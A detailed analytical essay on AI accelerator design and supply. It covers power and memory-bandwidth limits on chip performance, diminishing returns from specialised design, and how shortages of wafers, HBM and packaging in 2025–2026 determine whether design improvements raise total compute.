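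When a chip's power is fixed, the gain from adding multipliers depends on the voltage. If a designer doubles the number of multipliers on a die without increasing its power, each multiplier must use half as much as before. If clock speed is proportional to voltage, power is proportional to the cube of the voltage, so voltage and clock speed must both fall to 79% of their old values. Twice as many multipliers at 79% of the speed give 1.59 times the output. In practice, clock speed often falls faster than voltage, which reduces the gain. A power curve fitted to the highest and lowest speeds of NVIDIA's experimental 5-nanometre chip gives about 1.3 times the output.

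The voltage can't fall indefinitely. A transistor needs a certain voltage to switch on, and circuits become very slow near that threshold. Manufacturers can lower the threshold, but the transistors then leak more current. Once a chip reaches its lowest practical voltage, a designer who doubles the number of multipliers must halve the clock to stay within the same power limit, so output doesn't rise.

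The power densities of recent accelerators are consistent with a limit on heat. The H100 is rated at 0.86 watts per square millimetre of logic silicon, including the power for its memory. The 1,000-watt version of the B200 is rated at about 0.63, and the B300 at about 0.88. The difference between the B300 and the H100 is within the uncertainty about the B300's die area, so the B300 does not clearly concentrate heat more than the H100. NVIDIA may have chosen these power levels because of data centres' power supplies as well as the chips' temperature.

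### What liquid cooling changes

Liquid carries heat away faster than air, so it allows more power per square millimetre. Google's liquid-cooled TPU v3, for example, had about 1.5 times the rated power per square millimetre of the TPU v2. Better cooling can also reduce leakage, which rises with temperature.

But liquid cooling barely changes the energy that each operation needs. Pedram and colleagues wrote that, even in 2016, removing heat from the whole system was a harder problem than removing it from the die. Data centres are also limited by their power supply. A site with 100 megawatts available for accelerators can run about 71,000 B300s at their rated 1,400 watts, however it cools them. Liquid cooling can therefore raise the compute from each wafer, but it does little for a company that has no spare electricity.

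### When more arithmetic adds nothing

A chip can have enough power and still leave most of its multipliers idle because data arrives too slowly. The roofline model describes this limit. It uses a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

*attainable performance = the smaller of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)*

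The B300 can perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 8 trillion bytes per second from its HBM. It therefore has to perform 5,000/8, or 625, operations for each byte it reads to reach its peak speed. Adding multipliers doesn't speed up work that requires fewer operations per byte.

Multiplying large matrices can exceed this threshold. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations, but the two matrices and their result contain only 3*n*² numbers. At one byte per number, the intensity is 2*n*/3 operations per byte, or about 2,700 when *n* is 4,096. Training a model and reading a long prompt both involve such multiplications, so they can benefit from faster arithmetic.

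The chip reaches such intensities only if it reuses data. Pedram and colleagues point out that a simple program would read the whole second matrix again for every row of the first, which takes about *n*³ reads. Programs avoid this by dividing the matrices into *b*-by-*b* blocks that fit in on-chip memory. This cuts memory accesses to 2*n*³/*b* + 2*n*², so the intensity is close to *b* for very large matrices. If a designer doubles a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth, the blocks must be twice as wide to keep the chip busy, and each block takes up four times as much on-chip memory.

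Generating text for a few users is much harder to speed up. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the weights and the key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured this on a B300 running Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in 8 bits with about 16,000 tokens of context. The table compares their measurements with the roofline for one step, in which each user gets one token.

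| | One user | Sixteen users |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7.2 billion | 115 billion |
| Data read | 3.9 GB | 32 GB |
| Arithmetic intensity, operations per byte | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Time for arithmetic at the 8-bit peak | 0.0014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| Time to read the data at full bandwidth | 0.49 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Measured time | 2.15 ms | 6.35 ms |

For one user, doubling arithmetic capacity would save at most 0.0007 of 2.15 milliseconds, or 0.03%. Doubling memory bandwidth would save about 11%. Most of the remaining time doesn't depend on the model's size, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute it to software and the work of scheduling many small operations. *The Configuration Wall* (2025) extends the roofline model to include a related delay, the time a processor spends setting up an accelerator before each task.

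Many real workloads are less extreme. *Defying Moore* divides a workload into parts limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays, with shares of 64%, 26% and 10% for language models. If only the arithmetic became twice as fast, the whole workload would run 1/(0.32 + 0.26 + 0.10), or about 1.5, times as fast. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only 2.8 times as fast.

### Larger batches and more memory

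The usual remedy is to serve more users at once, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them. With 8-bit weights, each user adds about two operations per byte of weights. If weights were the only data, about 310 users would be enough to keep the B300's arithmetic units busy.

However, each user has a separate key-value cache. In the Qwen3 example, the cache takes up 1.9 GB per user, so the intensity can't exceed about 3.8 operations per byte at any batch size. More multipliers would not help this workload. Shorter conversations, or models that store less for each token, would raise this limit. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token. With 16 users, the B300 produced about five times as many tokens per second in total, but the wait tripled.

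More and faster HBM helps directly, as the H200's large advantage over the H100 on DeepSeek R1 showed. But HBM is often in short supply, and the logic factory can't make up a shortfall.

Designers could instead enlarge the memory on the die, usually SRAM (static random-access memory). But SRAM has shrunk slowly from node to node. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite Google's estimates that its density at 7 nanometres was about a fifth of what ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have given, and that moving to 5 nanometres raised it by only about 13%. From 45 to 7 nanometres, the energy of an arithmetic operation fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, while the energy of reading a small SRAM block fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4. Because density has risen so slowly, a finer node wouldn't give designers much more memory, and on a fixed node they have to take the area from something else. Larger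 memories also need longer wires, and Pedram and colleagues estimate that the energy of an access grows roughly with the square root of the memory's size.

Groq and Cerebras accept this trade-off and keep a model's weights in SRAM. Cerebras spreads them across a wafer-sized chip. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips with 500 MB of SRAM each, or 128 GB in total. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second on one of these racks running Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, with 100,000 tokens of context.

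That speed requires a lot of silicon. Gemma 4 31B fills at least 64 of the chips. The 8-bit weights of DeepSeek R1 would fill about 1,340 chips, or more than five racks, before storing any conversations. Eight H200s can hold the same model. NVIDIA reduces the problem by using the LPX alongside ordinary GPUs, which can store the conversations in their HBM. SRAM designs are attractive when users will pay for fast answers, but they don't necessarily produce more tokens from each wafer.

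### Does specialisation run out?

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to measure how much of the progress in specialised chips came from design. They used datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip's node, size, clock speed and power limit should allow it to do. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted, and called the result the chip specialisation return.

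The performance per square millimetre of Bitcoin-mining chips rose 510-fold in about four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and dividing that out leaves a factor of only 1.7 for design.

The pattern was similar in other mature fields. The fastest video-decoding chip had 64 times the throughput of the slowest, but its specialisation return was no better. Frame rates in computer games rose four- to sixfold in six years, while the return changed by factors of 0.95 to 1.44 in the five examples the paper shows in detail. Returns improved more for image-recognition networks on reconfigurable chips, by up to sixfold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff thought this was because the field was young, and expected the returns to level off.

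The same study also found that the first GPU design on a new node tended to use its transistors less well than the last design on the old one, and that later designs on the same node did better. This supports the idea that better designs can get more from an unchanged process, though the average return hardly changed from 65 to 16 nanometres.

A post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, gives two reasons why returns from better chip designs would diminish. Some tasks, such as the fixed calculation in Bitcoin mining, are so simple that there are few good ways to build them. Other tasks speed up mainly when a chip has more parallel units, which need more transistors. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's simulations of 16 applications, parallel units were the main source of higher performance, which supports the second reason. In theory, designers could replace a calculation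 with a stored table of all its answers, but such tables soon become impractical. A table for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs 256 entries, while one for two 16-bit numbers needs more than 4 billion.

### Testing the forecast against AI chips

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also forecast how far chips could improve by the 5-nanometre generation, which they took to be the last. They projected 1.4 to 2.5 times the performance of the best existing chips for GPUs running games, and 2.1 to 3.4 times for neural networks on reconfigurable chips. They made no forecast for GPUs running AI.

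The games forecast would have been badly wrong for AI. NVIDIA's P100, from the newest GPU generation in the forecast's data, performed 21.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100, from the 5-nanometre family, performs 990 trillion, or 47 times as many. Much of the difference comes from matrix units, which are of little use to older games.

The broader argument is better supported. A simplified version of their method can be applied to the decade from the K20X to the H100. Performance rose about 125-fold over that period, excluding sparsity and weighting each operation by its number of bits. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors and a clock a little over twice as fast, which together account for a factor of about 25, so design contributed a factor of about 5. Most of that could come from the introduction of matrix units in the V100, which gave a gain of about 4.3 after adjusting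 for transistor density. If every operation counts equally, whatever its number of bits, the contribution of design rises to a factor of about 20.

Since the H100, the return at a given precision has fallen. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 but performs only 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations, a return of 0.87. The return is about 1.7 if each chip uses its narrowest format, but that gain comes from halving the bits. These figures fit the pattern Fuchs and Wentzlaff described, in which a new type of hardware brings a large gain once and later designs improve mostly by adding transistors.

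*Defying Moore* is more optimistic about design. Its model suggests that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up language models by at most 2.9 times, because a finer node doesn't make external memory faster. It also concludes that Galileo, a 12-nanometre chip modelled in the paper, could outperform the A100 and H100. Even if this is right, it is consistent with diminishing returns, because the paper compares a specialised design with GPUs that still carry general-purpose circuits, and removing those circuits gives a one-time gain.

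### How far chips are from their theoretical floors

A designer on a fixed node can't close most of the gap between a chip's energy use and the theoretical minimum, because the transistors and wires need far more energy than that minimum. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In a circuit that Manohararajah and Thangarasa designed for a 5-nanometre-class process, an 8-bit multiply-add takes 246 femtojoules (2.46 × 10⁻¹³ joules). That is enough energy, in principle, to erase more than 80 million bits, but a multiply-add probably needs no more than a few thousand logic steps.

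Published estimates for real chips vary widely because they measure different things. Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that GPUs running games could become only 1.4 to 1.7 times as energy-efficient by the 5-nanometre node. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of a 1,000-fold gain in AI efficiency in ten years, which would require efficiency to double every year. The plan includes better models and new ways to stack memory and logic, so redesigning chips on an unchanged manufacturing process could provide only part of that gain.

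Exstill's paper gives a more concrete energy floor for one task, producing a token with Qwen3-1.7B after about 16,000 tokens of context. Manohararajah and Thangarasa counted 3.6 billion multiply-adds per token, which take 0.89 millijoules at 246 femtojoules each. The B300 used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user, 1,120 times the floor, and 347 millijoules per token when serving 16 users, 391 times the floor.

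This floor depends on a particular model, context length, number format and circuit, so it is not a law of physics. It also excludes the energy used to move data. A 4-bit circuit or a lower voltage would lower the floor, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa report one of 0.29 millijoules for a different model of similar quality. The task also puts the GPU at a disadvantage, because a B300 is built for much larger models and batches. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that carefully tuned software would roughly halve the gap between the GPU and their own chip design.

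The B300's arithmetic circuits are much closer to the floor. If the chip could sustain its peak 8-bit rate at 1,400 watts, each multiply-add would use 560 femtojoules, including the energy for memory and control. That is only 2.3 times the energy Exstill's circuit uses, so better multipliers could save little. Nearly all of the 391-fold gap comes from moving data and from time when the multipliers are idle.

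Exstill proposes a chip built around one model architecture, with all its data in on-chip memory. The company calculates that a die of at most 575 mm² would run an unchanged Qwen3-1.7B at 17,512 tokens per second and use 3.0 millijoules per token, or 3.4 times the floor. Exstill measured that each additional user lengthened the B300's step by 0.28 milliseconds, so the GPU couldn't exceed about 3,600 tokens per second on this task with the same software. Exstill's design would produce at least 14 times as many tokens per square millimetre of logic silicon as the B300, and it would need no HBM. But the company hasn't made the chip, and this version could hold only one conversation and a model far smaller than most accelerators serve.

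## When does a better design raise total output, given shortages of wafers, packaging and memory?

A better design raises the world's total compute only if it gets more compute from whichever input is running short. An accelerator maker needs logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its customers need electricity. Extra supplies of one don't make up for a lack of another. Exstill's proposed chip would need no HBM, and in a memory shortage that could be as valuable as its speed.

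### The scarcest input sets the total

Suppose that *W* is the yearly supply of logic wafers, *C* the supply of packaging wafers, *H* the supply of HBM and *P* the electric power that data centres can add in a year. (TSMC assembles CoWoS packages on separate 300 mm wafers, which carry the wiring between the logic dies and the memory.) The small letters *w*, *c*, *h* and *p* stand for the amount of each input that one accelerator takes up, with an allowance for dies and packages that fail. Then

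*total compute = performance per accelerator × the smallest of W/w, C/c, H/h and P/p*

The input with the smallest ratio is the binding input, because more of the others would add nothing.

A redesign might give each accelerator 1.5 times the performance but need 1.5 times as much HBM, with no change in silicon, packaging or power. The table covers the case where packaging and power are plentiful. Its unit of compute is one million old accelerators.

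| Situation | Accelerators the wafers allow | Old accelerators the HBM allows | New accelerators the HBM allows | Total compute, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers short, HBM plentiful | 1.0 million | 1.6 million | 1.07 million | 1.0 → 1.5 |
| Wafers short, a little spare HBM | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 0.8 million | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| HBM short, wafers plentiful | 1.6 million | 1.0 million | 0.67 million | 1.0 → 1.0 |

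If HBM is plentiful, the redesign raises total compute to 1.5 times its old level. If the company can get only 20% more HBM than the old design needed, it runs out of HBM before it runs out of wafers, and total compute rises to only 1.2 times its old level. If HBM is already short, the company makes a third fewer accelerators, each 1.5 times as fast, so total compute doesn't change. It also needs a third fewer wafers, but it can't turn the spare ones into accelerators without more HBM.

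If the same input limits production before and after a redesign, total compute rises by the gain in performance per unit of that input. Harvesting and smaller dies give more chips per wafer, but each extra chip needs its own package and HBM, so they don't raise total compute when HBM is the limiting input. A faster chip with the same memory, package and power limit is a more dependable improvement because it gets more compute from every input.

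Real chips differ a lot by this test. The table shows how much peak performance per unit of each input changed between NVIDIA's recent accelerators. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. The packaging column gives rough estimates based on the areas of the logic dies and memory stacks.

| Chips and number format | Per mm² of logic | Per unit of packaging area | Per gigabyte of HBM | Per watt |
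|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 → B200, 16-bit | about 1.15× | about 1.4× | 0.95× | 1.6× |
| B200 → B300, 8-bit | 1.0× | 1.0× | 0.67× | 0.9× |
| B200 → B300, 4-bit | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.0× | 1.3× |

The B300 is almost exactly the redesign in the example, with 1.5 times the B200's peak 4-bit performance and 1.5 times its memory. Making B300s instead of B200s raises total peak 4-bit compute by half if wafers or packaging are the limiting input, but not at all if HBM is.

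Comparing chips by peak performance understates the value of memory, however. The H200 has 1.76 times as much HBM as the H100 and no more arithmetic performance, but it processed up to 5.1 times as many tokens in the DeepSeek R1 tests, or up to 2.9 times as many per gigabyte of HBM. For large models, putting more HBM on each accelerator can therefore raise useful output even when HBM is the scarce input.

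### Packaging ran short first, then memory

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how much of the world's packaging, HBM and advanced logic went to the four largest American designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon). They used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025, and the four companies' share fell to around 85%.

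The HBM supply tightened as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers took about two-thirds of the supply in 2024, 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to new accelerators such as the B300, which carried far more memory, and to American export controls, which shut out Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM in late 2024. The controls freed some memory for the American companies, but their demand soon absorbed it.

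The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones because Epoch AI measures HBM by its dollar value and has to guess when companies used the parts in their inventories. For example, NVIDIA's year-end stock accounts for much of the HBM use that Epoch AI assigns to the last quarter of 2025. But the annual estimates also show HBM supply tightening, as the four companies' share rose from about 66% to about 90%.

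The same four companies used only 10 to 12% of the world's 3-to-5-nanometre logic wafers in 2025, depending on which Epoch AI estimate one uses. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks that year. TSMC's lines were busy, but AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. They couldn't do the same for inputs that already went almost entirely to AI. In the formula, *W* is therefore the number of wafers that AI companies can obtain, which may be much larger than the number they use now. In late 2025, a redesign that only shrank the logic die would have saved some money but added little compute.

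A company can escape an industry-wide shortage by securing a larger share of the supply. NVIDIA's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market roughly doubled, so its share of the market rose from 46% to 69%. A design that needs more memory can therefore raise its owner's output, but when HBM supply is the limit, part of that gain comes from reducing competitors' production.

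### N3 wafers ran short in 2026

Until recently, AI companies used few of TSMC's N3-family wafers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more of them in 2025 than the four AI designers together. Then NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to N3 at about the same time, as did the processors and network chips in the same racks.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It forecast that TSMC would run its N3 lines above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand. It judged that logic wafers had become the main bottleneck, that memory was likely to be next, and that packaging was easing. It also noted that TSMC had no reason to build packaging capacity for wafers it couldn't make.

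A design that saves only one input can therefore raise output only until another input runs short. Suppliers try to keep packaging, memory and logic roughly in balance, because any excess sits idle. If there are enough wafers for 1 million accelerators and enough packaging for 1.05 million, a redesign that doubles the number of chips per wafer raises output by only 5% until suppliers add packaging capacity.

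### Late 2026: several shortages at once

By July 2026 packaging was again a serious problem. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He said the shortage was worse in packaging than in wafers, and he welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Chip-testing equipment was also in short supply. In September the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* that packaging was still holding back wafer shipments and that orders were spilling over to Intel, ASE and Amkor.

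On its October earnings call, TSMC still judged demand to be higher than supply and said it was adding N3 factories, according to AlphaSense's summary, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). When NVIDIA reported results in November, interim chief executive Colette Kress also said that demand exceeded supply. According to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*, she listed wafers, packaging and substrates (the boards under the packages) among the critical components NVIDIA was trying to secure.

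Analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 expect TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to reach 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, about twice the level of a year earlier, and 260,000 at the end of 2028. The number of accelerators may grow more slowly because packages are getting larger. Wei said in October that TSMC was producing packages five times the reticle limit and planned to reach nine and then 14 times, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. By area alone, a packaging wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size or five of the largest planned size. Bigger chips also take longer to test. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

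The memory shortage looks at least as severe and is likely to last longer. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. It expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). The article also puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply. SK Hynix predicts that demand for memory will exceed manufacturing capacity until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

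Memory makers have an interest in telling customers to order early, but NVIDIA, their largest customer, appears to believe them. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

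HBM is probably the input that most limits the industry's output in late 2026, because the reported shortfall is very large and HBM makers don't expect it to ease soon. But Wei's remarks suggest that some TSMC customers would run short of packaging first, and a company with good memory contracts might be limited by N3 wafers instead. Because all three are so scarce, a chip that performs better with the same memory and package is a much safer way to add compute than one that only saves silicon.

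### Is electricity the real limit?

Electric power limits how many accelerators can run but not how many TSMC can make. In January 2026 Wei said that cloud companies had told him they began planning their power supplies five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). TSMC also checks how its customers' data centres are progressing, so that its chips don't sit in storage. In October TSMC still took a positive view of power supplies in the United States, but the following month Kress named land, power and buildings as critical constraints.

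Rental prices also suggest that chips are scarcer than electricity. Customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Hopper accelerators agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). If electricity were the main constraint everywhere, owners would want to replace their H100s with B200s, which do 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt. The high rents imply that they would rather keep both running. A site can still run out of power, in which case a more efficient design adds compute there even if it uses more silicon.

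### Why a cheap wafer can be worth so much

Logic silicon is a small part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent about $52.1 billion on components in 2025: $31.5 billion on HBM (60%), $8.3 billion on packaging (16%), $7.0 billion on logic (13%) and $5.3 billion on other parts. Halving the logic silicon needed for the same compute would have cut the total by less than 7%, compared with 30% for halving the HBM.

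The gap has probably widened since then. HBM reached about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025, and memory prices have risen a lot in 2026. One brokerage estimated that memory of all kinds would make up 40% of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, up from 14% the year before (Kim, 2026, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*).

But when wafers are short, one can be worth much more to a chip company than it costs. NVIDIA's B200 costs an estimated $6,400 to produce, including $900 for logic. It would sell for about $25,600 if NVIDIA earned its company-wide gross margin of about 75% on the chip. One more wafer would yield about 19 chips, which would bring in about $486,000. Their memory, packaging and other parts would cost about $105,000. NVIDIA could therefore pay up to about $380,000 for the wafer before it lost money, more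 than 20 times the roughly $17,500 that an N5 wafer costs.

Suppose a redesign gave 15% more of these chips per wafer. If wafers were plentiful, NVIDIA could make the same number of chips with 13% fewer wafers and save about $2,300 for every wafer it used before. If wafer supply limited output, it could sell 15% more chips and earn about $57,000 more per wafer. If HBM supply limited output, the extra dies would have no memory, so the benefit would again be only $2,300. These figures are only illustrative, since NVIDIA mostly sells complete systems and a large increase in supply would lower prices.

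TSMC has chosen not to raise its prices enough to reflect the wafer shortage. Wei said in July that customers couldn't survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering increases of 5 to 10% on advanced wafers for 2027, and up to 25% for customers who want more than their original allocation, though TSMC hasn't confirmed this. Even a 25% increase would add only about $230 to the cost of a B200. Memory makers have raised prices more freely, and Wei joked that he was jealous of one company's 86% gross margin. Designers therefore face the HBM shortage as a higher price and the wafer shortage mostly as orders that TSMC can't fill.

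### Taking wafers and memory from other products

Because price doesn't determine who gets the wafers, TSMC has to choose between customers. Chiam and colleagues found that it clearly prioritized AI companies over consumer electronics companies in 2026. Accelerators bring in more money because they use larger dies and more complex packages, and they account for most of TSMC's growth.

Phones are the main source of N3 wafers that could be moved to AI. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of them to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if memory and packaging were available. That is only about six Rubins per wafer, a third as many as the B200s from an N5 wafer. The estimate may therefore allow for low early yields or for the other N3 chips in each Rubin rack.

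A better chip design can add as much compute as a large reallocation of wafers. If AI uses 60% of N3 output, a 15% rise in performance density adds as much compute as giving AI another 9% of total N3 output, which would require TSMC to take more than a fifth of the N3 wafers that its other customers use.

There is also a limit to how many wafers can be reallocated to AI from other products. In 2025 AI used about a tenth of advanced wafers, so in principle its supply could have grown tenfold without a new factory. Raising AI's share of N3 output from 60% to 86% would multiply its supply of N3 wafers by 1.43 without new capacity. Taking all the remaining N3 wafers would then add only 16%. Design gains will matter more for N3 output as fewer wafers are left to reallocate, provided that memory isn't the limiting factor.

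Falling phone sales may speed up the process. Expensive memory is raising phone prices, and Samsung's analysts expect worldwide phone shipments to drop by more than 10% in 2026. But TSMC's smartphone revenue grew by 10% in the third quarter, so phone makers weren't reducing their total capacity at that point. Some are moving to the newer N2 node, which frees N3 wafers without a fall in phone production. TSMC expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

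Shifting memory production from consumer products to AI gives up three to four bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM, because HBM takes up that much more wafer capacity per bit. According to Chiam and colleagues, a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. The same wafers would therefore supply only about 20 to 27% of HBM demand. They consider a 10% cut more realistic, which would supply around a tenth. Memory makers also have less reason to switch than they used to, because ordinary memory has become about as profitable as HBM.

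### New capacity takes years

TSMC can't quickly add N3 wafers because it has run out of space in its cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines. A new factory takes two to three years to build. Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027.

Stratechery traces the shortage to a decline in TSMC's annual capital spending in 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies began to spend heavily on AI. Spending less was a reasonable way to limit risk, since nearly all of a chip factory's costs are fixed and an idle factory loses money quickly. But it left customers with too few chips. Stratechery argues that only serious competition from Samsung or Intel would persuade TSMC to build more.

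TSMC is now spending $60 to 64 billion a year and has nearly 20 factories under way. Its second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and new N3 factories in Tainan and Japan should follow in 2028. Tools could cause delays, since they reportedly take as long as eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Memory makers face similar waits, and one new $13 billion SK Hynix plant isn't due to open until 2030. Analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect supply to cover only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027.

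### Older nodes draw on a separate supply of wafers

A company that keeps making chips on N5 doesn't have to compete for N3 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 2.2 million N5-family wafers and 1.3 million N3 wafers in 2025. NVIDIA uses both supplies, with Blackwell on 4NP (part of the N5 family) and Rubin on N3P, and Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. When the supply of N3 wafers is the limit, a better N5 design adds to total compute without reducing the output of N3 chips.

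Capacity for different nodes isn't completely separate. TSMC is converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers, and it shares some capacity among N7, N5 and N3. N5's share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 33% to 28% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but total revenue rose by 16%, so N5 wafer revenue hardly changed. So far, the conversion seems to have slowed N5's growth more than it has reduced its output.

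N5 and N3 accelerators also compete for packaging and memory. Rubin carries as much HBM as the B300, so Dean's performance forecast implies about 2.4 times as much compute per gigabyte. Rubin's HBM4 needs more wafer capacity per bit than the B300's memory, so the gain in compute per memory wafer is smaller, at about 1.8 times. If HBM supply limits production, every B300 that NVIDIA makes in place of a Rubin lowers total compute. N5 accelerators raise total compute only when they use memory and packaging that the available N3 dies can't use.

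## Could modern designs make older factories useful for AI?

SemiAnalysis expected AI to take 86% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2027, so companies that want more chips may have to consider older factories, such as the 7-nanometre line at TSMC that made NVIDIA's A100. In a March 2026 podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis whether new designs could make such lines useful for AI again. The question followed from Dylan Patel's forecast that extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, will be the main limit on AI compute by 2030. Factories can make 7-nanometre chips without these machines by printing the finest layers in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet ones.

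### The argument for 7-nanometre wafers

Dwarkesh Patel first compared the chips at equal precision. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and he put the B100 at a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as many. His B100 figure is too low for the whole chip, which performs about 1,800 trillion, but it is roughly right for each of its two dies. The faster B200 performs about 3.7 times as many operations per second as the A100 per square millimetre.

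His next premise was that part of this gain comes from design and would carry over to an older process. TSMC's figures support this. Moving to N5 improved density and speed enough to give about 2.1 times the performance per square millimetre, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for design. Design's share may be larger, since on-chip memory shrank much less than logic.

Finally, he assumed that 7-nanometre capacity is about as large as 3-nanometre capacity, which he put at 150,000 wafers a month, though he said he didn't know the numbers offhand. He thought the old lines might supply another 50 to 100 gigawatts of chips even if each of their wafers gave only half as much compute.

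### What operations per second leave out

Dylan Patel objected that the chips had different design targets. NVIDIA built the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic, Hopper mainly for 8-bit and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit, so a 16-bit comparison understates the progress. But a new 7-nanometre chip could also use the narrower formats, so this is a weak reason not to use older production lines.

DeepSeek's production system already used 160 GPUs. His main objection was that chips made on an older node do less work, so the same model would need even more of them, and more of its data would have to cross the slow links between chips. As evidence he cited Blackwell's twentyfold lead over Hopper. But both generations belong to the N5 family, so a finer node can't explain that lead. A company could also combine the memory, packaging and networking behind it with 7-nanometre dies. He agreed that some of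 these improvements would transfer, but said that others, including some of what NVIDIA does in Rubin, would not, and he didn't list them.

Dylan Patel expected companies to put more old dies in one package, but said that larger packages run into limits on cooling, memory bandwidth and networking. Tesla's Dojo, for example, joined 25 dies in a wafer-sized unit but had no HBM. It was excellent for image-recognition networks but poor for language models.

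He added that any packaging method that works for 7-nanometre dies probably works for 3-nanometre dies too. This argument is strong when packaging or memory is scarce, because newer dies make better use of both. It is weaker if only advanced wafers are scarce, because the alternative to a 7-nanometre chip is then no chip. He conceded that the industry might go "crazy enough" to reuse the old lines if extra compute became worth the higher cost and power.

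### A rough estimate per wafer

Suppose a company redesigned the B200 for a 7-nanometre line, with two dies of about 800 mm² and fewer circuits on each. By TSMC's figures, each die would do a little under half as much work as an original B200 die and use about 15% more energy per operation. The table uses 16-bit performance and assumes 38 working dies per wafer in every case, the same number as in the earlier B200 estimates.

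| Chip | H100-equivalents per wafer | Power of those chips |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 7 nm | 12 | 15 kW |
| Redrawn B200, 7 nm | 21 | 11 kW |
| B200, N5 family | 43 | 19 kW |

A modern design would therefore get about 1.7 times as much compute from a 7-nanometre wafer as the A100 does, but still only half as much as an N5 wafer provides. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that the loss would be half relative to N3, but it would be closer to 70% if Dean's factor of 1.7 for the move to Rubin's node is right. The power figure is optimistic because it assumes that everything in Blackwell's efficiency except the process would carry over. If the new chip were no more efficient than the A100, the chips from each wafer would draw 27 kilowatts.

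At 150,000 wafers a month, a year's output would be about 38 million H100-equivalents, drawing 19 to 48 gigawatts. That is less power than Dwarkesh Patel suggested, but more compute than the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce in all of 2026.

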